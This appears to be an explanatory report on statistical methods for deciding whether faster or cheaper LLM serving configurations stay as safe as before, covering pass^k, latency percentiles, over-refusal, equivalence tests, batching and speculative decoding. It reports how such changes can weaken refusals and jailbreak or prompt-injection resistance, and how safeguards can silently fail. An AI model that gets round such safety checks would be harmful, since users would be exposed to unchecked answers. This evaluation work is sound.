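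Spotify's published rule for online experiments combines both kinds of test. The company ships a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly and the experiment shows that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a set margin. In addition, no metric may get significantly worse, and checks of the experiment's quality must find no problems. The success metrics need a correction for multiple testing because a single false positive among them would meet the requirement for an improvement. Because every guardrail must pass, the guardrail tests don't need this correction, but the experiment needs more users to keep its overall power.

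For a cheaper version of Model M, cost could be the success metric, with refusals and jailbreak resistance as the guardrails. Spotify's quality checks, such as whether the two user groups are the expected sizes, would correspond to gate coverage. However, a margin that is harmless for minutes of music played may be unacceptable for help with a weapon.

### Repeated trials

A language model can refuse a request once and comply with the same request a minute later. A gate that runs each prompt once will miss some of these failures. Song therefore uses a measure called pass^k, which comes from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. A case passes only if all $k$ trials succeed:

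$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}\prod_{j=1}^{k} x_{cj},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $x_{cj}$ is 1 if trial $j$ of case $c$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. One failure makes the product for that case zero.

The metric pass@k looks similar to pass^k, but it counts a case as a success if any trial succeeds. That suits a capability test, which checks whether the model can do something at all. For safety, it would be badly misleading, because a model that leaks private data in half of its attempts would score about 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

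Comparing pass^k with the ordinary rate shows whether failures are spread across prompts or concentrated in a few. Suppose a model refuses 98% of the time overall. If every prompt has the same 2% chance of failure, pass^5 is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. If the model always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the others, pass^5 stays at 98%, and the developer can look for what the failing prompts have in common. When failures are spread out, an attacker may succeed by asking again.

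Song recommends three to five trials and requires 100% on safety rules. A model that fails on a prompt 10% of the time would still pass all five trials 59% of the time. But a model that fails only one trial in 1,000 would be rejected about 39% of the time by a suite of 100 prompts with five trials each. A larger suite would reject it more often, so a team under pressure to release would have a reason to keep the suite small. The gate should therefore fix the number of prompts as well as the pass mark.

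Repeating or rewording a prompt is no substitute for adding new ones. If twenty privacy prompts each pass all five trials, that gives 100 successes, but the 95% upper limit on the share of similar prompts that would fail at least once in five trials is still about 14%.

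## How should changes in latency, cost and over-refusal be reported?

A gate can set limits on speed and cost as well as safety. Maiorano's, for example, required 95th-percentile latency below 15 seconds. Teams also publish these measurements separately to show that a new version is faster or cheaper. A claim such as "30% faster" is easy to misread because it could refer to the time until the answer starts or until it finishes, and to typical requests or the slowest ones.

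### Latency, throughput and cost

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding). Time to first token is the wait before the answer begins, which depends mostly on prefill and any time spent in a queue. End-to-end latency is the time until the last token arrives, so it also grows with the length of the answer. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests a system completes per second. Processing more requests together usually raises throughput but can make each user wait longer.

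Reports should state where in the system latency was measured. *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress internet draft and not an adopted standard, gives an illustrative system in which the model takes 180 milliseconds (ms) to produce its first token. A gateway that checks and routes requests adds 15 ms, a filter on the prompt adds 45 ms and a filter on the answer adds 12 ms, for a total of 252 ms. Both 180 ms and 252 ms are correct times to first token for this system, so a reader learns very little from comparing one company's figure for the model alone with another's figure for the full system.

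For rented hardware, cost follows from throughput:

$$\text{cost per million tokens} = \frac{\text{hourly price}}{3600 \times \text{tokens per second}} \times 10^6.$$

*The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas* (Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of speeding up one 7-billion-parameter model. Its cheapest acceptable configuration cost $0.106 per million tokens on an A100 GPU rented at $1.39 an hour, which implies about 3,640 tokens per second. Its best configuration for quick responses ran on a more expensive H100 and cost $4.62 per million tokens, about 44 times as much. Both costs come partly from a simulator calibrated on real runs. A report that took its latency from the H100 configuration and its cost from the A100 one would describe a combination that neither configuration offers.

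The formula assumes a busy server. At half the load, each token costs twice as much. Cost per request also depends on answer length, which can mislead readers who care about safety, because refusals are short. Suppose Model M's normal answers average 400 tokens and its refusals 40. If over-refusal rises from 2% to 12% of harmless requests, the average answer shrinks from 393 tokens to 357. Cost per request then falls by about 9% if it is proportional to output, even though the only change is that the model refuses more harmless requests. Tumkur and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing every prompt at 512 tokens and every output at 128. A team that lets answer length vary should also report the average length.

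### Medians and the slowest requests

Half of all requests finish within the median time, and 95% finish within the 95th percentile. These two times can move in opposite directions. Chunked prefill, for example, splits long prompts into pieces so that short requests don't wait behind them, but the long requests then take longer. Suppose Model M's team turns on chunked prefill and times 1,000 requests, 900 short and 100 long.

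| Time to first token | Off | On | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each short request | 400 ms | 300 ms | −25% |
| Each long request | 1,200 ms | 1,800 ms | +50% |
| **Mean** | 480 ms | 450 ms | −6% |
| **Median** | 400 ms | 300 ms | −25% |
| **95th percentile** | 1,200 ms | 1,800 ms | +50% |

Median and mean latency can both improve while the product becomes much slower for a customer who mostly submits long documents. A report should therefore give both the median and the 95th percentile.

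Estimating the 95th percentile takes a larger sample than estimating the median. If the team had timed only 100 requests in the same proportions, a 95% confidence interval for the 95th percentile would run from the 90th to the 99th fastest response. After the change, that interval is 300 to 1,800 ms. With 1,000 requests, the interval runs from about the 936th to the 964th fastest response, all of them to long requests, so the slowdown is clear.

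### What an operational delta needs

A change in latency, cost or over-refusal is a difference between two configurations, so the report has to name the baseline and say what the team held constant. Both configurations should be tested with the same prompts and the same load. Load includes how many requests arrive at once, how long the prompts and answers are, and whether each simulated user waits for a reply before sending the next message.

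The same change can have very different effects on different GPUs. Tumkur and colleagues found that AWQ, the 4-bit compression method that Kadadekar also tested, cut the time per output token to 0.53 of the baseline on an H100, 0.49 on an A100 and 0.34 on an L4, a cheaper chip. A claim that AWQ makes a model "three times as fast" would be about right on the L4 but not on the other two.

Reports should give absolute values beside every percentage. A 25% cut shortens a 400 ms wait by 100 ms and a four-second wait by one second, and only the one-second cut is likely to change how the product feels. Absolute values also prevent a common ambiguity. A "60% speed-up" may mean that the wait fell by 60%, or that the system does 60% more work per second, in which case the wait fell by only 37.5%.

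For the chunked-prefill example, a complete entry could read:

> We compared Model M 1.2 with chunked prefill on against a baseline with it off. Time to first token, measured at the client, fell from 400 to 300 ms at the median (−25%) but rose from 1,200 to 1,800 ms at the 95th percentile (+50%). Each configuration received the same 1,000 prompts, 20 at a time, on one A100 GPU. Both used the same software versions, which the appendix lists.

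Some timings are diagnostic and should not be reported as operational results. Stepanek (2026), in *Fail-Closed Lowering of Resident KV Claims onto LLM Serving Runtimes*, studied whether serving software keeps track of cached text that it has agreed to keep for reuse. In one set of 30 runs that deliberately made reloading fail, one operation took a median of 187 ms and a 95th percentile of 204 ms. Stepanek labels these timings as diagnostics, not measurements of serving overhead, time to first token, throughput or production performance, and warns that a shorter time in some rows "is not a speedup result". The warning is justified because the runs were small and used a single GPU, and with 30 runs the 95th percentile depends on the one or two slowest. Another author could easily copy such a number into a comparison table, so the restriction should appear next to the number.

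### A speed-up that depended on the compiler version

Software versions can affect latency as much as hardware does. PyTorch, a common framework for running models, has a function called torch.compile that uses a compiler called Triton to turn a model into optimised GPU code. Banterhearts' *Phase 6 Decision Whitepaper* (2026), from an independent research project, reports an experiment that tested Triton 3.3.1, 3.4.0 and 3.6.0 with the same GPU and model. Compiling the model sped up prefill by 62.82% under one version and by 0.84% under another. Timings without compilation barely changed between versions, so a general change in the machine is an unlikely explanation.

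The project itself reported this result, from an experiment on one model and one GPU, an RTX 6000 Ada. A replication in vLLM, a widely used serving program, was still pending. The result therefore shows that a compiler update can erase a speed-up, but not how often that happens.

Measurements by Tumkur and colleagues give some independent support for recording the software, though they did not vary the compiler. They ran three measurement campaigns on different physical machines with the same version of vLLM, and their timings drifted by less than 1.5%. If timings are that repeatable when the software stays fixed, a large shift after an update probably isn't noise.

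Banterhearts measures sensitivity to the software with Cohen's d, the difference between two versions' average timings divided by the typical spread of timings within each version. It bars comparisons across versions when d is 2 or more, and the measured values ranged from about 14 to 49. But d can be large even when the slowdown is small. If one version takes 100 ms and another 101 ms, and repeated runs vary by only 0.05 ms, d is 20 even though no user would notice the difference. The fall from 62.82% to 0.84% is much better evidence that the change matters.

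The whitepaper calls for teams to publish a six-item description of their software and hardware, but lists the items differently in two places. Together the lists cover eight items: the GPU, the versions of Triton, PyTorch, FlashAttention (a library for part of the model's computation) and vLLM, the cache implementation, the compile mode and the exact version of the team's own code. All eight are worth reporting because they fit in a few lines of an appendix and help others reproduce the result.

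### The overhead of a safety classifier

A safety classifier slows a product down by an amount that depends on where the classifier runs. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tests a probe that detects harmful prompts from a model's internal activations. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its main models have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters.

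Run on its own, the probe takes 26 ms, because the prompt first has to go through a model to produce the internal activity. If the product already runs that model, the probe can share the same forward pass (one trip of the prompt through the network) and adds only 4 ms. The 4 ms figure is the right latency increase to report for a company that serves the model and can read its internals. A company that reaches its main model through someone else's API would have to run a second model for the probe, so 26 ms is the closer estimate. On the 180 ms baseline in Gaikwad's example, 4 ms would be a 2% increase and 26 ms a 14% increase.

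Separate classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms. Llorente-Saguer timed them on a desktop GPU (RTX 3090) and the probe on a laptop GPU (RTX 3070 Mobile), so the difference in latency was not measured under matched conditions. The classifiers were also much larger than the models the probe read.

A method's overhead is hard to judge without its accuracy, so the table gives the share of harmful prompts each method caught when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts.

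| Method | Harmful prompts caught | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 79.7% | 4 ms shared, 26 ms alone |
| WildGuard (7B) | 99.6% | 50 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 93.2% | 74 ms |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 30.4% | 90 ms |

At that threshold, the probe missed about one in five harmful prompts, while WildGuard missed one in 250. A team might reasonably accept an extra 46 ms of latency for the lower miss rate. ShieldGemma was both the slowest and the least accurate, so a slower model does not necessarily give better protection. None of these tests included adversarial prompts, long conversations or languages other than English.

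A single average latency can hide how much a filter's speed varies between types of request. In another of Gaikwad's illustrations, a filter passes an ordinary request in 8 ms but takes 45 ms to clear one that looks suspicious. It blocks an obvious attack in 3 ms and a subtler one in 67 ms. An average over all four would change with the mix of traffic even if the filter stayed the same. Gaikwad therefore asks for latency by type of decision, and for the effect on harmless traffic next to the detection rate. If only latency and detection were reported, a filter that blocked every request within 1 ms would look good on both.

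Reports should also state whether the filter waits for the complete answer or checks it as it streams. Waiting delays the first token, while checking during streaming adds small pauses throughout the answer, which time to first token does not measure.

### RealGuard: better accuracy and lower latency

Sometimes a new safeguard is both more accurate and faster. GuardReasoner, an existing guard model, writes out its reasoning before it labels a conversation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a guard that does this reasoning in its internal states instead. A separate decoder can write an explanation afterwards if someone asks for one. At 8 billion parameters, with eight inputs processed at a time, the results were:

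| | GuardReasoner | RealGuard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean F1 over three labelling tasks | 83.95 | 84.91 | +0.96 points |
| Time per decision | 792 ms | 56.83 ms | −93% |
| Time per decision with an explanation | 792 ms | about 302 ms | −62% |

A report should show the two gains together but on separate rows, as here, because neither explains or strengthens the other. The last row is needed because GuardReasoner's time already includes its written reasoning, while RealGuard's explanations take another 245 ms. RealGuard is 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner without explanations, but only 2.6 times as fast for a company that needs one for every decision.

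The reported improvement also depends on the baseline. Qwen3Guard-Gen, another 8-billion-parameter guard, scored 84.50 in 63.6 ms under its looser labelling. RealGuard's advantage over that baseline shrinks to 0.41 points and about 7 ms.

These results are useful for choosing a guard but don't amount to a release claim. F1 combines missed harms and false alarms, so a reader can't tell how many dangerous requests would get through. The three tasks are labelling harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses, and a product might depend on only one of them. Liu and colleagues tested the guard on benchmarks rather than in a product that had to meet a release condition. They acknowledge that the guard's explanations can sound fluent while supporting a wrong decision.

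### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is harder to classify than latency. It inconveniences users, much as a slow answer does, for example when a model refuses to explain how to kill a process in Linux. A developer can also make it a release condition, for instance by requiring the model to decline no more than 3% of harmless requests. But a change that reduces over-refusal can also make the model answer harmful requests more often.

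Refusals of harmful and harmless requests may depend partly on the same mechanism inside the model. Llorente-Saguer cites earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity stopped it refusing harmful requests, while adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones. A model without the direction would have very little over-refusal but would be unsafe. Filters have a similar trade-off, because a more permissive threshold lets through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

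Suppose two versions of Model M each receive 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests declined | 392 (98%) | 360 (90%) |
| Harmless requests declined | 40 (10%) | 8 (2%) |
| Correct decisions out of 800 | 752 (94%) | 752 (94%) |

A developer could truthfully announce that over-refusal had fallen by 80% with no loss of overall accuracy, even if the model now answered 40 harmful requests instead of 8. A report should always give over-refusal next to the refusal rate on harmful requests, with both measured on the same configuration. To judge whether a small fall in that refusal rate is acceptable, the team has to set an equivalence margin beforehand.

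Banterhearts treats over-refusal as a service-quality problem and recommends monitoring it without raising a safety alarm. Its example is storing the model's cache at 8-bit instead of 16-bit precision. On XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, this changed 133 of 11,778 paired decisions. Of these, 87 became refusals and 46 became answers, a net rise in refusals of 0.35 percentage points. Refusals of harmful requests in the paper's other test sets did not change, so treating the rise as a quality problem is reasonable.

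However, the small change doesn't show how often a model refused to begin with. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 declined 37.2% of the XSTest prompts at both precisions. If those prompts were all harmless, the model was already refusing far too often before anyone changed the cache.

The 450 prompts that Banterhearts describes as benign may not all have been harmless. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast, and Llorente-Saguer used only the safe ones. If the 450 include the unsafe prompts, some of the refusals were correct, and some of the 46 newly answered prompts may have been harmful. An over-refusal rate is accurate only if the prompts are labelled correctly, so the report should state which subset the team used and who judged it harmless.

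Gaikwad asks testers to attribute refusals to their source where possible, since the model, a filter, a business rule or a traffic limit can each cause one. Separating traffic limits is especially important for safety, because a server that rejects harmful requests only because it is overloaded will seem to have a high refusal rate until the load drops.

### When an operational result can block a release

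If a company set a limit on latency or cost in advance as a condition of release, the report should label that condition as commercial, so that readers don't mistake meeting it for evidence of safety.

Latency can also affect safety when a safeguard has a deadline. Suppose Model M's filter has 100 ms to check each answer, and the service sends the answer unchecked if the filter takes longer. If the filter's 95th percentile latency is 120 ms, at least 5% of answers reach users without a completed check. If the service withholds late answers instead, the same delay causes over-refusal. A team whose service sends late answers unchecked should report the time limit as a safety condition and measure the filter's latency under the heaviest load it expects.

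An operational gain does not offset a failed safety condition, because speed is not evidence about harm. Tumkur and colleagues report a similar case for answer quality. With a simple 8-bit cache, throughput stayed normal but the model answered none of 200 mathematics questions correctly, so they excluded that configuration from their recommendations.

A gain in speed does not excuse a model that narrowly misses its accuracy criterion. Tumkur and colleagues required each compressed model to keep 95% of the original's accuracy. The AWQ version took only about a third of the original's time per token on the cheapest GPU, but it answered 144 of the 200 questions correctly, two short of the 146 it needed. The 95% margin of error on that score is about 6 percentage points, so the test is too small to show whether the model really falls short. When answers were extracted more leniently, it matched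 the original, which suggests that it had trouble with formatting, not arithmetic. The margin of error and the extraction result are both reasons to run more questions or to revise the criterion openly for the next test.

If a model fails a safety condition, making it faster can increase the harm. A model that answers 1% of harmful requests can produce twice as many harmful answers an hour if the service handles twice as many requests. Lower prices also let an attacker make more attempts on the same budget.

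A team can still give up part of an operational gain for better protection. The 8-bit version of Model M answers 0.6 seconds sooner than the 16-bit version, so the team could add a classifier that takes 74 ms and keep most of the improvement. The team would then have to rerun the failed safety test with the classifier on.

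## When can a report say that a faster configuration is as safe as the old one?

Model M's developer wants to process requests in larger batches to make the system cheaper to run. The team sends the same 100 harmful prompts to the old and new configurations. The refusal rate falls by one percentage point, and the difference is not statistically significant. If the team then reports that the new configuration is as safe as the old one, it claims more than the test showed.

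A significance test assumes that the two configurations have the same refusal rate, and rejects that assumption only if the results would be unlikely under it. A non-significant result can therefore mean that the rates are the same or that the test was too small to detect a difference.

A stricter significance level, normally the more cautious choice, makes a check easier to pass when passing means finding no significant difference. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) describes a check that a faster method of generating text produced the same mix of tokens as the ordinary method. The check failed only if the p-value was below 0.01, so the method passed with a p-value of 0.029. At the usual 5% level, the same data would have counted as a difference.

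### Paired prompts and McNemar's test

A comparison is usually most precise when both configurations receive the same prompts. Most prompts will get the same decision from both. The useful information is in the discordant pairs, where one configuration declines a prompt and the other answers it. If only the old configuration declines $b$ of $n$ prompts and only the new one declines $c$, the change in the refusal rate and its standard error are

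$$\hat d = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}.$$

McNemar's test checks whether the discordant pairs go one way more often than chance would explain. If the change had no effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way.

The table applies this to two tests of different sizes. The last two rows concern equivalence with a margin of 3 points.

| | 1,000 pairs | 100 pairs |
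|---|---|---|
| Declined only by the old configuration | 14 | 2 |
| Declined only by the new configuration | 9 | 1 |
| Change in refusal rate | −0.5 points | −1.0 point |
| McNemar's exact p-value | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 90% interval for the change | −1.3 to +0.3 | −3.8 to +1.8 |
| Equivalent within 3 points? | Yes | Not shown |

The difference is not significant in either test. The small test has the higher p-value, but it provides much weaker evidence that the configurations are alike.

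### Testing for equivalence

To show equivalence, a team assumes that the configurations differ by enough to matter and tests whether the data rule this out. Before testing, it sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference from the baseline that it will treat as unimportant, such as 3 points. It then runs two one-sided tests (TOST) to check whether the data rule out a fall of 3 points or more and a rise of 3 points or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the team can claim equivalence within 3 points. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end.

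With 1,000 pairs, the interval of −1.3 to +0.3 fits inside the margin. With 100 pairs, the interval extends to −3.8, so the true fall could be larger than the team had agreed to accept. The smaller test doesn't show that the new configuration is worse either, so the team needs more prompts.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, used this method to compare ways of speeding up a model. A judge model rated answers on a seven-point scale, and Kaplan set a margin of 0.3 points before the run. One of the speedups should not change the model's output, but on a Llama model its average rating differed by −0.14 points, with a 95% interval of −0.27 to −0.01. The difference is statistically significant because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval lies inside the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by the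 standard Kaplan set.

The formula above works badly when very few pairs disagree. If none do, it gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the true difference is known exactly. An exact calculation is safer. If none of 100 pairs disagree, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the share of prompts that flip in a given direction is 2.95%, just inside a 3-point margin. One flip in that direction raises the limit to 4.7%, which is outside the margin.

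### The minimum detectable effect

A report of a null result should state the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a test of that size would probably find. "Probably" usually means with 80% power at the 5% significance level, which gives roughly

$$\text{MDE} \approx 2.8 \times \text{SE}.$$

For the test with 1,000 pairs, this is about 1.3 points. The approximation is inaccurate for the small test, but the figure can be calculated exactly. McNemar's test cannot reach significance unless at least six prompts flip, and if exactly six flip, they must all flip in the same direction. The true fall has to be about 7.8 points to give an 80% chance of seeing six such flips in 100 prompts, so the team's test would probably have missed a fall from 90% to 85%.

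A team can also calculate how many pairs it needs. If a share $d$ of pairs is likely to disagree and the configurations are truly equal, an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin $\Delta$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,d}{\Delta^2}$$

pairs. With a 3-point margin, that is about 220 pairs if 2.3% of them disagree and about 950 if 10% do. A narrower margin quickly becomes expensive, because halving the margin takes four times as many prompts.

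### Choosing the margin

A 3-point margin may be too generous for a safety measure. If Model M answers 2% of harmful requests, a 3-point fall in refusals would raise that to 5%, or two and a half times as many harmful answers. The report should express the margin both in points and as a change in the number of failures. For a severe risk, a team may want a margin of half a point, and it will need thousands of prompts to show equivalence.

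For refusals of harmful requests, only a fall in the rate matters, so the team can drop the test for a rise and check only the lower end of the interval. It should still test separately for a rise in over-refusal.

Margins also add up over several changes, just as small differences between successive models do. If a team allows a 3-point loss for each of larger batches, a compressed cache and a faster decoding method, the final system could be 9 points worse than the original. The team should therefore compare the final combination with the original baseline.

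### Batching

Servers process requests in batches because a GPU can handle many at once in little more time than one takes. Batching would not change an answer in exact arithmetic, but computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 rounds down to 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050.

Changing the batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds numbers. In *Lossless but Not Free*, processing the final tokens in a batch of five instead of one at a time shifted the model's scores for possible next tokens by up to about 0.1. This was enough to change the model's choice when the top two tokens were nearly tied. A different token near the start of an answer could turn a refusal into compliance.

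*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this problem. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, also ran the quantization study, and both works used small models. All four studies used temperature zero, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

The first study covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Changing the batch conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels and 0.14% of capability labels, which suggested that batching affected safety more than ordinary ability. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the automated scorer had mislabelled one refusal. Correcting for this reduced the safety rate from 0.51% to about 0.16%.

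Kadadekar distinguishes "discovery sensitivity" from "operational magnitude". The discovery rate of 0.51% is how often the automated screen flagged a change, which is useful for finding fragile prompts. The operational rate of 0.16% is the better estimate of how often the model's behaviour changed on the test prompts. Reporting the risk as 0.51% would overstate it about threefold.

The corrected rate depends on one reviewer's judgments of only 63 cases. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the genuine share is 18% to 39%. That uncertainty alone means the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 0.10% to 0.23%. The reviewer also checked only cases the scorer had flagged, so the correction leaves out any real changes the scorer missed. Even a perfect correction would apply only to benchmark prompts, not to customers' requests.

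The second study extended the test to 15 models and did not find the same safety skew. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, and the rate of safety changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. A model's type of safety training did not detectably predict its rate. Kadadekar describes that result as "no detectable association at the available power", which is the right wording because a null result from 15 models does not prove that training type is irrelevant.

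Models whose text changed more often under batching also had more changes in their safety labels, with a correlation of 0.909. Part of that correlation is inevitable, because a label can hardly change unless the text does. Measuring text changes could still be a quick way to choose which models to test first.

The direction of the changes varied between studies. In the second study, 159 answers became refusals and 81 refusals became answers, so batching made those models slightly more cautious on balance. In the third study, 28 of 31 changes were in the unsafe direction. A report should give the count in each direction, because a net change near zero can hide many harmful changes.

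The third study tested whether a model's answer depends on which other requests share the batch. Kadadekar found no overall effect, but the minimum detectable effect was 4.7 points, about 30 times the corrected rate of 0.16% from the first study. The null result therefore cannot exclude an effect as small as 0.16%. Kadadekar could also confirm that requests had run together in only 22.1% of cases. If the effect occurred only in those cases, it would have to be about 21 points there to average 4.7 points overall. The result does make a large general effect less likely, and Kadadekar interprets it that way.

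The last study is the strongest evidence about the cause. Kadadekar reran 55 cases that had changed before. 22 labels changed again with the standard vLLM serving software, but none changed with batch-invariant kernels, which are GPU code designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. With these kernels, every answer was also identical word for word. This is evidence that the order of calculation caused these changes on that hardware and software. Kadadekar had selected the cases for being unstable, so 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often batching changes answers.

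To avoid the problem, a team could use batch-invariant kernels and measure their effect on speed. Otherwise, it should test refusals at the batch size it will use in production, as Kadadekar recommends.

### Speculative decoding at temperature zero

Speculative decoding speeds up a large target model by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the target model then checks in one pass. Under the standard rule, if the target model gives a token probability $p(x)$ and the draft model gives it $q(x)$, the system accepts a proposed token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the part of the target's distribution that the draft did not cover. The total probability of producing token $x$ is then

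$$\min\big(p(x), q(x)\big) + \max\big(0,\, p(x)-q(x)\big) = p(x),$$

which is what the target model would have produced alone. The draft model affects the speed but not the distribution of answers. At temperature zero, the target model always picks its top token, so the output should be identical apart from rounding.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, tested whether this holds for safety in practice. The main experiment used three pairs of Llama and Qwen models and 953 prompts, with and without speculative decoding. Kadadekar assessed the results with a screen called TAIS, which has three criteria:

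- *Effect size.* Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two rates that gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, must be below 0.1.
- *Equivalence.* The two one-sided tests must show equivalence within 3 points on each task.
- *Identical text.* The screen records how many paired answers match exactly. At least 99.5% earns a "strong" flag, and anything lower earns a "moderate" flag if the system meets the other two criteria.

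In the main experiment, 90.66% of answers matched exactly under the standard rule. Of the 267 that differed, 10 changed their safety label. Overall refusal rates for harmful requests were the same with and without speculative decoding.

Kadadekar also trained a draft model to prefer harmful answers. On its own, this draft refused 2% of harmful requests in a held-out check, compared with 93% for the normal draft. When the unchanged target model checked its proposals, all 4,006 outputs were identical to those with the normal draft. The theory predicts this, and the comparison is a useful check for software errors. The outputs would also be identical if the server had ignored the draft, so a report should include how many of each draft's proposed tokens the target model accepted.

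### A 3-point margin and an 8-point detectable effect

Kadadekar reports that 25 of 27 comparisons passed the equivalence test. The other two had perfect scores both with and without speculative decoding, so the formula gave a standard error of zero and the test could not give a valid result. Kadadekar reasonably does not count them as evidence of harm, but using an exact test would have been better than making an exception for them.

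The paper also gives a minimum detectable effect of 7.4 to 8.3 points for each model pair, which seems to conflict with equivalence within 3 points. If the detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors, the 90% interval extends 4.3 to 4.9 points on either side of the estimate. An interval this wide cannot fit inside a 3-point margin, even when the observed difference is zero.

Pairing can explain part of the discrepancy. In McNemar's tests of a second acceptance rule, typical acceptance, only 2 to 4 of the 953 paired results disagreed for each pair of models. Even if four disagreed and all were in the unsafe direction, the paired interval would be about −0.8 to −0.1 percentage points, well inside the margin. For this comparison, the evidence of equivalence is stronger than the stated detectable effect suggests. It is weaker for each individual task, since the set of harmful requests has only 100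 prompts.

However, Kadadekar's published script for the screen takes only the total number of safe answers from each configuration, so it cannot use the pairing. For a model that refuses 79 of 100 requests under both configurations, an unpaired 90% interval for the difference in refusal rates is about ±9.5 points. The paper's example report marks this result as equivalent.

One of Kadadekar's results is difficult to defend even with pairing. In a comparison of two 16-bit number formats, fp16 and bf16, only 36% to 53% of outputs stayed identical. One model's safe rate on jailbreak prompts rose by 2.7 points, and Kadadekar's table lists this as a pass. A real equivalence test would require the upper end of the interval to be below 3 points, only 0.3 above the observed rise. That would take at least 7,900 pairs, but the bf16 run produced about 4,000 outputs per model pair across all tasks.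 The pass seems to mean only that the observed difference was smaller than the margin.

Kadadekar chose the effect-size cutoff of 0.1 after seeing the results, and calls this "a real methodological weakness". The cutoff is about four times the largest h in the comparisons used to set it, which was 0.024. Kadadekar suggests 0.2 as a conservative alternative, but a higher cutoff makes it easier to claim equivalence. If the baseline refusal rate is 79%, the rate can fall by about 4 percentage points before h reaches 0.1, and by almost 9 before h reaches 0.2. The equivalence test would still apply, but only if the team calculates it correctly.

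### Repeated prompts and a missing baseline

Kadadekar added 48,072 samples to the main experiment, but they contain much less information than 48,072 independent samples would. Half come from repeating the runs with two random seeds. At temperature zero the seed has no effect, and the two sets of outputs were identical. A report should therefore give the number of distinct prompts beside the number of samples.

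In one additional run, a 70-billion-parameter target model using speculative decoding refused 83.9% of 700 harmful requests (95% interval 80.9% to 86.4%). The 700 requests appear to be 100 prompts, each run under seven settings. For 100 independent prompts, the interval would be about 76% to 90%.

Kadadekar did not run the 70B model without speculative decoding, so its refusal rate of 84% could be an improvement, a decline or no change. The paper rightly reports the run separately and does not count it as a pass. However, Banterhearts' whitepaper includes the 70B model's 4,006 unpaired outputs in the 64,855 "paired samples" it cites for the same research.

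The paper limits its conclusion to temperature zero, one version of vLLM, two model families and the tested prompts. But its broader impact discussion argues that the result gives developers grounds to skip a dedicated safety check when they turn on speculative decoding at temperature zero. This goes too far. The theory already predicts that a correct implementation will be safe, so a test is needed mainly to find out whether a particular implementation is correct.

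### Faulty implementations

Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) later supported that concern in *Testing Processor Contracts in Speculative Decoding Engines*, which reports software that broke the standard guarantee. Many systems adjust a model's token scores before it chooses a token, for example to ban certain words or prevent an answer from ending too early. During speculative decoding, some versions of two popular programs gave these adjustments the wrong information. In one program, a minimum-length rule counted draft tokens that the target model had not yet approved, so it allowed answers to end too soon.

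On one prompt, the probability of a particular first token differed by at least 60 percentage points between ordinary and speculative decoding. Ding and colleagues selected that prompt in a pilot. They make no claim about how often such errors occur, and they did not measure refusals. The result still matters for any product whose safeguards adjust token scores, because a similar fault could disable a safeguard without changing the model.

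When the test finds no difference, a report can say that the faster configuration was "not rejected", but not that it conforms to the specification.

Kaplan shows another way to catch software faults. He included standard speculative decoding among the methods he tested because it should leave answer quality unchanged, so any difference would point to an error in the experiment. This check exposed two defects during development.

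### Relaxed acceptance rules

The standard guarantee also disappears if a developer relaxes the acceptance rule to increase speed. In *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six such "lossy" methods at temperature zero. They measured how much of the target model's advantage over the draft model each method kept, with 100% matching the target and 0% the draft. The table gives their results for 8-billion-parameter target models, with the lossy figures averaged over all six methods and a range of settings.

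| | Qwen3, standard | Qwen3, lossy | Llama 3, standard | Llama 3, lossy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 101.9% | 78.2% | 90.9% | 68.2% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 91.5% | 70.0% | 98.3% | 75.5% |
| Programming | 94.7% | 87.4% | 93.3% | 81.4% |
| Mathematics | 100.0% | 93.2% | 97.6% | 91.5% |

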